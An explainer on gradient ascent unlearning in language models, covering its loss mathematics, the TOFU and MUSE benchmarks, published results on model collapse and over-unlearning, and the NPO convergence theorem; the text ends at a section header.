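# Gradient Ascent Unlearning in Language Models and Why It Collapses

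## What unlearning asks of a language model

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Gradient ascent unlearning is the simplest way to attempt this with a language model. It resumes training on the unwanted text but reverses the direction of each update, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Researchers often use it as a baseline for newer methods. After too many updates, however, the model loses abilities unrelated to the unwanted text and often writes gibberish.

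Privacy law first motivated research on unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. Copyright holders object to models that reproduce their books and articles. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

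### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

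Training compares this prediction with the token that comes next, the target token. The cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. It has no upper limit. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4, so a higher loss means the target token gets less probability than it would from a uniform guess.

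A simplified example uses a four-word vocabulary and a sentence about an invented author, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a …". The next word in the training text is "florist", but the model so far gives "doctor" a higher probability.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| florist (target) | 1.00 | 0.197 | 1.80 | 0.448 |
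| doctor | 2.00 | 0.534 | 1.47 | 0.319 |
| actor | 1.00 | 0.197 | 0.80 | 0.165 |
| soldier | 0.00 | 0.072 | −0.07 | 0.069 |

The loss starts at $-\log 0.197 = 1.63$. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each number in the model moved slightly, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p - 1$ for the target token and $p$ for every other token. A descent step of size one on the logits therefore raises the logit of "florist" by $1 - 0.197 = 0.803$ and lowers each of the others by its token's probability, which reduces the loss to 0.80.

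A real model computes its logits from its weights, often billions of weights, so gradient descent can change the logits only by changing the weights. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each step. The same weights also produce the predictions for every other text, so a step that changes the predictions for one sentence can change them for others.

### The retrained model as the standard

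An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. Training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce the retrained model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal as adjusting the existing model until it behaves like the retrained one.

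Retraining from scratch without a document is the standard for unlearning it because a document left out of training cannot affect the weights. No one can find and delete the document in a trained model's weights, because they don't store it as a separate entry.

The obstacle to retraining is cost. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, shows the most expensive runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. A company also can't always save up its deletion requests and retrain once. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning, give the example of two people whose requests arrive 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for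 each, so the company has to deal with the first before the second arrives. The appeal of methods that only adjust the existing model is that they cost very little by comparison.

Even perfect retraining may not keep certain content out of a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. An image model retrained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something close to him.

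### Stopping an output and matching a model that never saw the text

Unlearning can aim either to stop a model from producing a text or to make it match a model that was never trained on that text. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish suppressing content in a model's outputs from removing the effect of training data, and they warn that achieving one does not substitute for achieving the other.

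Which aim matters depends on the reason for the request. Suppression is a sensible target for hazardous knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) counts a model as having forgotten dangerous biology when it scores no better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, without comparing it to a retrained model. A privacy request can require more. Lee and colleagues imagine a patient who has asked for a record to be removed from a medical diagnosis model. If an outsider can work out that the record was once in the training data, that alone may link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats any of the record.

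A high loss on the forget set does not achieve both aims at once, because a retrained model is not especially bad at predicting text it has never seen. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked a model about the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents, it gave the answer from its training data, a florist and a game developer. A model retrained without that author's data replied that the father was a well-respected doctor and the mother a distinguished military officer. This reply is wrong, but it is fluent and plausible, and much of its wording overlaps with the correct answer.

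For example, in a simplified nine-token version of the original answer, only "florist", "game" and "developer" carry facts. The other six tokens are easy to predict from grammar and the question. Suppose the retrained model gives those six a probability of 0.9 each and the three factual tokens 0.05 each, for an average loss of about 1.1. A model that has memorised the sentence and gives every token 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Now suppose another model gives every token a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2. It will almost never write the sentence, so it meets the first aim. But it also fails on words like "was" and "a", which the retrained model predicts easily, and in that respect it is further from the retrained model than the original model was.

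Measurements on real text show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model released before the articles appeared, on a collection of BBC news articles, and fine-tuned a second copy on the retain set only. They then gave each model the opening of an article to be forgotten and scored its continuation with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first model scored 58.4, and the retrained one, which had never seen these articles, scored 20.8. On questions about the articles' contents, the scores were 63.9 and 33.1. Gradient ascent brought both of the first model's scores to exactly 0. This fully meets the first aim, but the scores should have fallen only to the retrained model's level. The model also scored 0 on questions about the retain set, so it had stopped giving useful answers to either set of questions.

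Too high a loss on the forget set can even reveal which texts were in it. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. Lee and colleagues note that a suspiciously high loss is also a clue, and call this failure over-unlearning. They tested how well such an attack could separate forgotten articles from comparable articles that no model had trained on, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. The attack scored 0.47 on the retrained model. On the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain loss, an extra training term that maintains performance on the retain set, it scored 108% higher, or about 0.98, which is nearly perfect separation. With ascent alone, it scored only 5% higher than on the retrained model, probably because ascent had ruined the model's predictions on all the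 articles and left little difference for the attack to detect.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, reports the same overshoot on different data. Its forgetting score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when less knowledge remains. The retrained model scored only 0.31, because it could still predict a good part of the answers, while ascent with a retain loss scored 0.97. On the privacy score, which is higher when a model is harder to attack in the way just described, the retrained model scored 1.00 and ascent with a retain loss scored 0.003.

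### The TOFU benchmark

Much of the evidence on gradient ascent comes from one benchmark, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), introduced by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). *K-Bench* (2026) still lists it among the three benchmarks that dominate the evaluation of unlearning. GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset, so the experimenter knows exactly what there is to forget.

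GPT-4 gave most of the first batch of 50 invented authors birth years between 1970 and 1980, and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". To make the authors more convincing, Maini and colleagues fixed attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance for each one.

The experiment first fine-tunes an existing model on all 200 authors, computing the loss only on the answers. This raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on the answers from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale of 0 to 1. The initial 0.36 is another example of a model doing moderately well on text it has never seen. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and keep the rest. The retrained model in TOFU is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Producing it takes little compute, but this setup means that TOFU tests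 the forgetting of facts learned in a brief fine-tuning, not those absorbed over a full training run. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Dorna and colleagues have since added Llama-3 models of three sizes, so TOFU figures from different papers are not always comparable.

TOFU reports two scores. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set, and it rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$ there is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers of the same form, $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$. If the correct answer names historical fiction as an author's genre, a wrong one might name romance. The truth ratio is

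$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\hat a_k \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long, and the paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact original wording. A model that knows the fact has a small $R$. One that has no idea has an $R$ nearer to 1.

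Each question in the forget set yields one value of $R$ for the unlearned model and one for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections of values by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and values above 0.05 count as meaningful forgetting.

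The same threshold is much harder to reach on the larger tasks. The 1% task has 40 questions, and by the test's formula a gap of about 0.30 is needed to push the p-value below 0.05. On the 10% task, which has 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 pushes it below 0.05. Before any unlearning, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had a p-value of 0.0005 on the 1% task and about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task. Comparing pairs of models fine-tuned on different retain sets gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99.

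Maini and colleagues ran a check that shows how specific this score is. They tested the base Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning, when it had never seen a TOFU author. It scored 0.165 on the 1% task but failed the other two, with 0.030 on the 5% task and 0.003 on the 10% task. Knowing nothing about the invented authors was not enough to pass, because the retrained model had learned about the other invented authors, and that had changed how it guessed about the missing ones.

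Model utility, the other score, measures how well the model keeps everything it should, using three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and general facts about the world. For each set, the benchmark measures the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score of the model's own answer, and the truth ratio, rescaled so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

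Forget quality and model utility should be read together. A model that outputs gibberish may give true and false answers similar, very low probabilities, and Maini and colleagues warn that its truth ratios can then resemble the retrained model's closely enough to earn a high forget quality. This does not always happen, since a model with random weights failed the test on all three tasks. But when it does, only the collapse in model utility shows that the model is broken, so Maini and colleagues plot the two scores against each other.

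## How gradient ascent unlearning works and its first results

Gradient ascent unlearning is an ordinary training loop with one sign changed, so anyone who can fine-tune a language model can also run it.

### The procedure

Each round starts with a batch of examples from the forget set. The program computes the usual cross-entropy loss on the batch, then the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights, whereas fine-tuning subtracts it. This repeats with another batch until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of passes through the forget set.

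The quantity to maximise is the total loss on each example, averaged over the forget set $D_f$:

$$L_f(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. With learning rate $\lambda$, each update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta_k)$$

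where a batch usually stands in for the whole forget set. Standard training software minimises whatever loss it receives, so in practice the programmer negates the loss and leaves everything else alone:

```
weights = weights of the trained model
repeat
    batch    = next examples from the forget set
    loss     = cross-entropy of the model on batch
    gradient = derivative of (-loss) with respect to weights
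    weights  = weights - learning_rate * gradient
until the stopping rule applies
```

When the forget set consists of questions and answers, the loss can be computed on the answers alone. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, found this much more effective than including the questions.

Gradient ascent unlearning needs only the trained weights and the text to forget. It uses no retain data, so the compute it requires doesn't grow with the size of the original training set, and a company can run it on a model whose training data it never had. It also doesn't need a reference copy of the model or replacement answers. But this means the objective has no penalty for damaging other abilities and no target for what the model should write instead.

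### Why ascent does not retrace training

The usual intuition is that gradient descent put the text into the model, so gradient ascent should remove it. Yao and colleagues describe ascent as reverting the change that descent made during training. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) explains that the loss on a memorised example is too low and that ascent raises it.

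A small enough ascent step raises the loss on the batch by about $\lambda$ times the squared length of the gradient. But raising the loss on a text does not bring back the weights the model had before it saw the text, because many different sets of weights give the same loss on it.

In the four-word example about Al-Kuwaiti's father, an ascent step doesn't exactly undo a descent step with the same step size. One descent step on the logits raised the probability of "florist" from 0.197 to 0.448. One ascent step lowers it only to 0.267, and a second lowers it to 0.109, well below where it started. The descent step raised the logit for "florist" by 0.803, but the first ascent step lowers it by only 0.552 because it computes its gradient at the new probability. Undoing the descent step exactly would require the gradient from before that step.

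Very small steps would nearly remove this mismatch if the model had trained only on the forget set, but real training mixes in a great deal of other text. Suppose the model trains on an article from the forget set at step 100 and an unrelated one at step 101. The update at step 101 and every later update depend on weights that the first article has already changed. Gradient ascent on that article from the final weights cannot recover the updates that the other articles would have produced without it.

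Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked this out for ordinary gradient descent. If training starts at weights $w_0$ and uses batch $x_i$ at step $i$ with learning rate $\eta$, the weights after $t$ steps are approximately

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla L(w_0, x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

The sum of gradients $\nabla L(w_0, x_i)$ treats every batch as if it came first in training. The order of the batches doesn't affect this sum, and removing an example only requires adding its gradients back. The terms $f(i)$ describe how earlier steps changed the gradients at later ones. They depend on the order of the data, and through them the forgotten example affects every step that came after it. With one example per batch, calculating all the terms that involve the forgotten example would take at least as much compute as training did.

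Thudi and colleagues therefore propose adding back only the gradients at $w_0$ and accepting the remaining error. Gradient ascent unlearning instead starts with the gradients at the final weights and recomputes them after every step.

A method called amnesiac unlearning comes closer to a literal reversal. As *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes it, the developer records how each batch changes the weights during training and, when a deletion request arrives, subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained forgotten data. Each record has one number per weight, so every stored record takes up as much space as the model. The result still differs from the retrained model, because subtracting a whole batch also removes what the model learned from the other examples in it, and later updates keep the indirect influence of the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning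 for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes the underlying point that a model's weights are not a sum of separate contributions from individual examples.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that the text a model learned last was the hardest to remove. If ascent retraced training, that text should have been the easiest to remove. They fine-tuned four copies of each of five Llama and Qwen base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets. One dataset contained refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you", and its place in the sequence varied from first to last. They then ran ascent on the refusals for one pass and measured how far the average log probability of such replies fell.

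On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the drop was 14.9 when the refusals came first and 2.9 when they came last. All five models forgot least when ascent directly followed training on the refusals. On the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became slightly more probable. Forgetting may start slowly because the loss on freshly learned text is very low, which makes its gradient small.

### From image classifiers to language models

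Gradient ascent unlearning began as a baseline for image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proposed removing information from a network by adding noise to its weights, and compared this with four simpler methods. One of them, which they called Negative Gradient, fine-tuned the network but reversed the direction of the updates for the images to forget. In their main description, training continues on the other images at the same time, although a table caption mentions only the images to forget. Later researchers shortened the name to NegGrad, and Melamed and colleagues credit Golatkar and colleagues with the first use of the method.

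On a set of photographs of ten celebrities, NegGrad worked well when the network had to forget one person entirely. The network then misclassified all of that person's photographs and none of the others, exactly as a retrained network did. When the network had to forget only 100 photographs of a person, a retrained network got 15.3% of them wrong, but the error after NegGrad was still 0%, probably because the person's other photographs were enough to identify the face. Even after forgetting a whole person, the network could quickly relearn the photographs, which suggested that much of the information was still in its weights. Later work on language models ran into the opposite problem, with gradient ascent making models forget too much.

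In October 2022, Jang, Yoon and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo is a family of open models trained on a large text collection called the Pile. For each run, they randomly picked 32 passages to forget from a set of 15,000 Pile passages, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from the models. They repeated the experiment with five different selections.

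The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and every batch contained all 32 passages, so one pass through the forget set was a single update. Each run stopped once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. This took about 17 updates for the smallest model and 11 for the largest. Unlearning in the largest model took roughly one four-millionth of the computation used to train OPT, another open model of the same size.

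Jang and colleagues measured forgetting by giving the model longer and longer openings of a passage and letting it continue each one. Their extraction likelihood is the average share of ten-token stretches in these continuations that also appear in the rest of the real passage. They tracked general ability with nine benchmarks of language understanding, commonsense and science, and with four dialogue tasks scored by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference reply on a scale of 0 to 100. They also reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

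| Model size | Extraction likelihood | Average benchmark accuracy | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9% → 1.0% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 578 |
| 1.3B | 67.6% → 1.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4% → 1.6% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter model almost stopped reproducing the passages and lost only 0.4 points of benchmark accuracy. Jang and colleagues concluded that ascent causes little or no loss of general ability in larger models. But in the smallest model, dialogue scores fell by nearly three quarters and perplexity rose more than thirtyfold. The larger models may have been more robust, but they also reached the stopping point in fewer updates, so this experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of running ascent for longer.

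### Damage that benchmark accuracy can hide

Even the 2.7-billion-parameter model was more damaged than its accuracy suggests. Its perplexity on the Pile rose by about 70%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model lost a quarter of its dialogue score while its average accuracy barely changed.

Accuracy can miss such damage because many benchmarks only compare the probabilities of a few possible answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.2. After ascent, these fall to 0.004 and 0.002, and nearly all of the remaining probability goes to unrelated tokens. The benchmark still counts the question as correct because the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. Perplexity depends on the probability itself, so for this token it rises from 2.5 to 250. When writing freely, the model would now choose one of the two sensible answers less than 1% of the time.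 It would then continue from the token it chose instead, so one bad token can lead to others.

Jang and colleagues similarly suggest that ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary, which raises perplexity but mostly leaves the most likely token unchanged. This may be enough to explain the results for the larger models. The smallest model degraded more, and its average loss on the Pile rose from about 2.9 to 6.4 per token.

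Some scores improved after unlearning. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best runs gained 8.0 points at 125 million parameters, 10.1 at 1.3 billion and 7.9 at 2.7 billion. Jang and colleagues had not expected this, and the cause remains unclear. The effect varied widely with the text chosen for unlearning. The smallest model started at 37.6%, and its five runs ended at 42.3%, 17.1%, 45.6%, 2.6% and 44.5%.

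These gains also made the average look better. At 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy over all nine benchmarks fell by 0.1 points, but without Lambada it would have fallen by about 0.6 points.

Different measures can move in opposite directions within a single run. In one run of the smallest model, the Lambada score rose by 6.9 points to 44.5% and average accuracy fell only from 43.4% to 42.0%, but dialogue F1 collapsed from 9.4 to 2.2. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the same model scored 57.6% before unlearning and exactly the same in four of its five runs afterwards. It probably gave the same answer to nearly every question both times, in which case the score is a poor measure of what it had kept.

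The samples of generated text are another warning sign. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model could complete a page of a publisher's addresses word for word. Afterwards, it drifted into phrases such as "Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." Another sample, which began with the opening of an artist's blog, kept repeating "I've been working on it for a while now." A model that had never seen these pages would more likely have written a plausible address or an ordinary blog post.

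### Stopping harmful answers

A year after Jang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues used ascent to stop models from giving harmful answers. Their forget set consisted of harmful questions and answers, which did not have to be in the training data. They counted any harmless output as a success, including blank space or nonsense, and did not try to match a retrained model.

Ascent suited this aim because it needs only examples of bad answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to make a model behave well, also needs good answers, which often means paying people to write them. Yao and colleagues also expected large language models to tolerate ascent better than small classifiers because the larger models have more capacity.

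Their first trials used ascent alone on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. A high loss shows only that the particular answers in the forget set have become improbable, and the model can still express the same harmful content in different words. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was also writing nonsense in reply to ordinary questions. When they asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer:". In the earlier experiment by Jang and colleagues, the GPT-Neo model of the same size had taken about 14 updates, so the small drops in performance they reported do not show that a model can remain usable through as much ascent as this task required.

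Yao and colleagues therefore added a retain loss, a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. It compares these predictions with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this term, the method also needs ordinary text and the original model as a reference. In some versions, they also trained the model to answer harmful questions with unrelated text.

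Gradient ascent with the KL term cut OPT-1.3B's share of harmful answers from 47% to 1% on forget-set questions, and from 53% to 3% on similar questions it had not trained on. RLHF brought the same model down to 4% and 7.5%, and took about fifty times as long. But the unlearned model's replies to harmful questions were mostly blank space or nonsense. Training on unrelated answers as well made these replies much more varied, but raised the share of harmful answers to 6%.

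The results were similar for copyrighted text. After fine-tuning on the first *Harry Potter* novel, Llama 2 7B leaked text from the book in 81% of extraction attempts. Unlearning reduced this to 0%, and most of the continuations were a single repeated character.

The tables label these results as gradient ascent, although they all include the KL term. The label matters for later comparisons because Yao and colleagues noted in the 2024 conference version of their paper that many newer studies were already using their method as a baseline. Results for ascent with a KL term provide little evidence of how well ascent alone would have preserved the model.

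## Why the ascent does not stop by itself

Ordinary training slows down because its updates on a text shrink as the model gets better at predicting it. With gradient ascent, updates on a well-memorised text start small, grow as the model forgets it, and then stay at nearly full strength however improbable the text becomes. Both patterns come from the same factor in the gradient of the loss.

### The push on the target token

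For a single token, the negated loss that ascent minimises is $\log p$. Written out with the softmax function, this is

$$\log p = z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_y$ is the target token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are those of the training loss with the signs reversed:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

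An ascent step of size $\eta$ on the logits therefore lowers the target's logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The factor $1-p$, which scales the decrease, always lies between 0 and 1.

In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks as the model learns. When the model gives the target a probability of 0.5, a training step raises the target's logit by half the step size. At 0.9 the rise is a tenth of the step size, and at 0.99 it is a hundredth, so training gradually slows by itself.

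*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) includes a more general argument about descent. Each sufficiently small descent step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Because the loss can't fall below zero, these squared lengths add up to a finite total over a whole run, so the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero. Ascent raises the loss, which has no upper limit, so the same argument doesn't limit how long large gradients can last.

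When the model gives a memorised token a probability of 0.99, the push under ascent is only 0.01. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99, 99 times as strong. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning loss, argues that the correction should instead be strong where the model is confident and weak where it has already forgotten.

The imbalance also occurs between tokens within a passage. Suppose the model still gives nine tokens of a ten-token passage a probability of 0.99 each, but ascent has already lowered the tenth to 0.01. The pushes on the nine memorised tokens add up to 0.09, while the push on the forgotten token is 0.99, so most of the update goes to the token that needs it least.

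### A four-token example

The table shows what happens to one target token in a four-token vocabulary. The target starts with a probability of 0.90, and the other tokens start at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Each step applies ascent directly to the logits with a step size of 1.

| Steps taken | Target's probability | Loss | Push at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
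| 4 | 0.811 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.693 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.222 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 2.66 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.0021 | 6.15 | 0.998 |
| 14 | 0.00004 | 10.09 | 0.99996 |
| 20 | 0.0000000003 | 22.08 | 1.00 |

The first four steps raise the loss by only 0.10, but the four steps from 10 to 14 raise it by 7.4. By then each step lowers the target token's logit by almost exactly 1 and raises the logit of the most likely other token by nearly as much, so the loss grows by about 2 per step for as long as the updates continue.

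Twelve steps of ordinary training from the same starting point would have raised the target's probability from 0.90 to only 0.963, and the push would have shrunk from 0.10 to 0.037.

The ascent update includes no measure of whether the model has forgotten enough. A uniform guess among four tokens would give the target a probability of 0.25, and ascent passes that value between steps 8 and 9 while the updates are still growing. If a retrained model would give the target a probability of 0.40, ascent comes close at step 8, with 0.422, but the next step lowers it to 0.222.

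The better the model has memorised a token, the longer the slow start lasts. With a vocabulary of only two tokens and a step size of 1, a target token with a starting probability of 0.90 takes about 6 steps to fall to 0.5. One that starts at 0.99 takes about 53, and one that starts at 0.999 takes about 505. Each then takes only about 6 more steps to fall below 0.0001. Someone watching the loss could therefore see almost no change for hundreds of updates and then have only a handful in which to stop.

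### An unbounded loss with a bounded push

The loss can grow without limit, but this does not imply that the gradient can too. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) states in its introduction that ascent produces "arbitrarily large gradients", but the proof in its appendix shows only that the loss has no upper limit.

The gradient at the logits is bounded. The push on the target is $1-p$, and the changes to all the other logits also add up to $1-p$, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$, which is never more than about 1.41. In the four-token example, the loss at step 20 is more than 200 times its starting value, but the push is only ten times as strong as at the start.

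The confusion probably comes from a factor of $1/p$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, which does become enormous as $p$ approaches zero. But ascent can change $p$ only through the logits, and softmax makes a very small probability respond very weakly to its logit. The two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_y} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = 1-p$$

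When $p$ is 0.0001, for instance, the first factor is 10,000 and the second is 0.0001 × 0.9999. Their product is 0.9999.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) calls $1/p$ the "inverse confidence" term and attributes excessive unlearning mainly to it. Ascent does concentrate on tokens the model has already forgotten, but $1/p$ alone greatly exaggerates the effect. Over the 20 steps in the table, $1/p$ grows more than three billionfold, while the push grows tenfold.

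The remedy it proposes works under either explanation. The remedy multiplies each token's term by the token's current probability, so the push becomes $p(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero as the model forgets.

Under plain gradient ascent, the loss keeps rising at a steady rate because the objective has no limit and the push on the target's logit never weakens. Researchers often describe the objective as "unbounded below", because the software minimises $\log p$, which runs from 0 down to minus infinity. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that this is why ascent has no incentive to preserve anything from the original model and ends in gibberish. That argument leaves out a step, because an unbounded objective can still have a push that fades. If ascent maximised $\log(1+L)$ instead of the loss $L$, the objective would still have no upper limit, but the push would be $(1-p)/(1+L)$. At a loss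 of 99, this would be about a hundredth of the ordinary push, and further forgetting would get slower and slower.

### How fast the model moves away from its starting point

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of models under ascent to this steady movement. Their Theorem 2 proves how fast the movement is in a simple case, logistic regression, where a model chooses between two labels. Each example is a list of numbers $x$. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and uses the sigmoid function to turn the score into a probability.

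The theorem compares ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO), the loss that Zhang and colleagues propose instead. NPO multiplies the ascent gradient by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the probability of the forgotten answer falls further below its value in the original model.

The proof needs several assumptions about the $n$ examples in the forget set:

- There are no more examples than weights, and no example is a combination of the others.
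- The lengths of the examples lie between two fixed positive limits, and the starting weights are not too large.
- The examples are nearly orthogonal, which means that a change in the weights that alters the score of one barely alters the scores of the others. The overlap allowed between any two of them is at most a constant divided by $n$.

Under these conditions, the distance between the starting weights and the weights after $t$ steps of ascent with step size $\eta$ satisfies

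$$C_1\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For NPO, with a step size of at most 1, the distance satisfies

$$K_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + K_2\,\frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \;\le\; \lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert \;\le\; K_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + K_3\,\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

$C$ and $K$ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of steps. The distance therefore grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the scores of the forget-set examples, so it measures how far the model's predictions on those examples have moved rather than how far its weights have moved.

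The proof for ascent is by induction on the steps. Because the starting weights and the examples are bounded, the push on every example starts above some fixed positive number. The examples are also nearly orthogonal, so the others can cancel at most half of an example's own update. Every score therefore moves toward forgetting, which strengthens the push on it. The same reasoning applies to the next step, so the movement never slows down.

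A single example of length 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose the model initially gives the example's label a probability of 0.90, and the step size and the parameter that controls how quickly NPO's push fades are both 1.

| Updates | Change in score under ascent | Change in score under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 90 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9.9 |

Gradient ascent and NPO are hard to tell apart over the first 10 updates. After that, ascent moves the score by the same amount with every update, while NPO needs about ten times as many updates for each further 2.3 points. NPO would need more than $10^{37}$ updates to move the score as far as ascent does in 100.

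### What the theorem leaves out in a transformer

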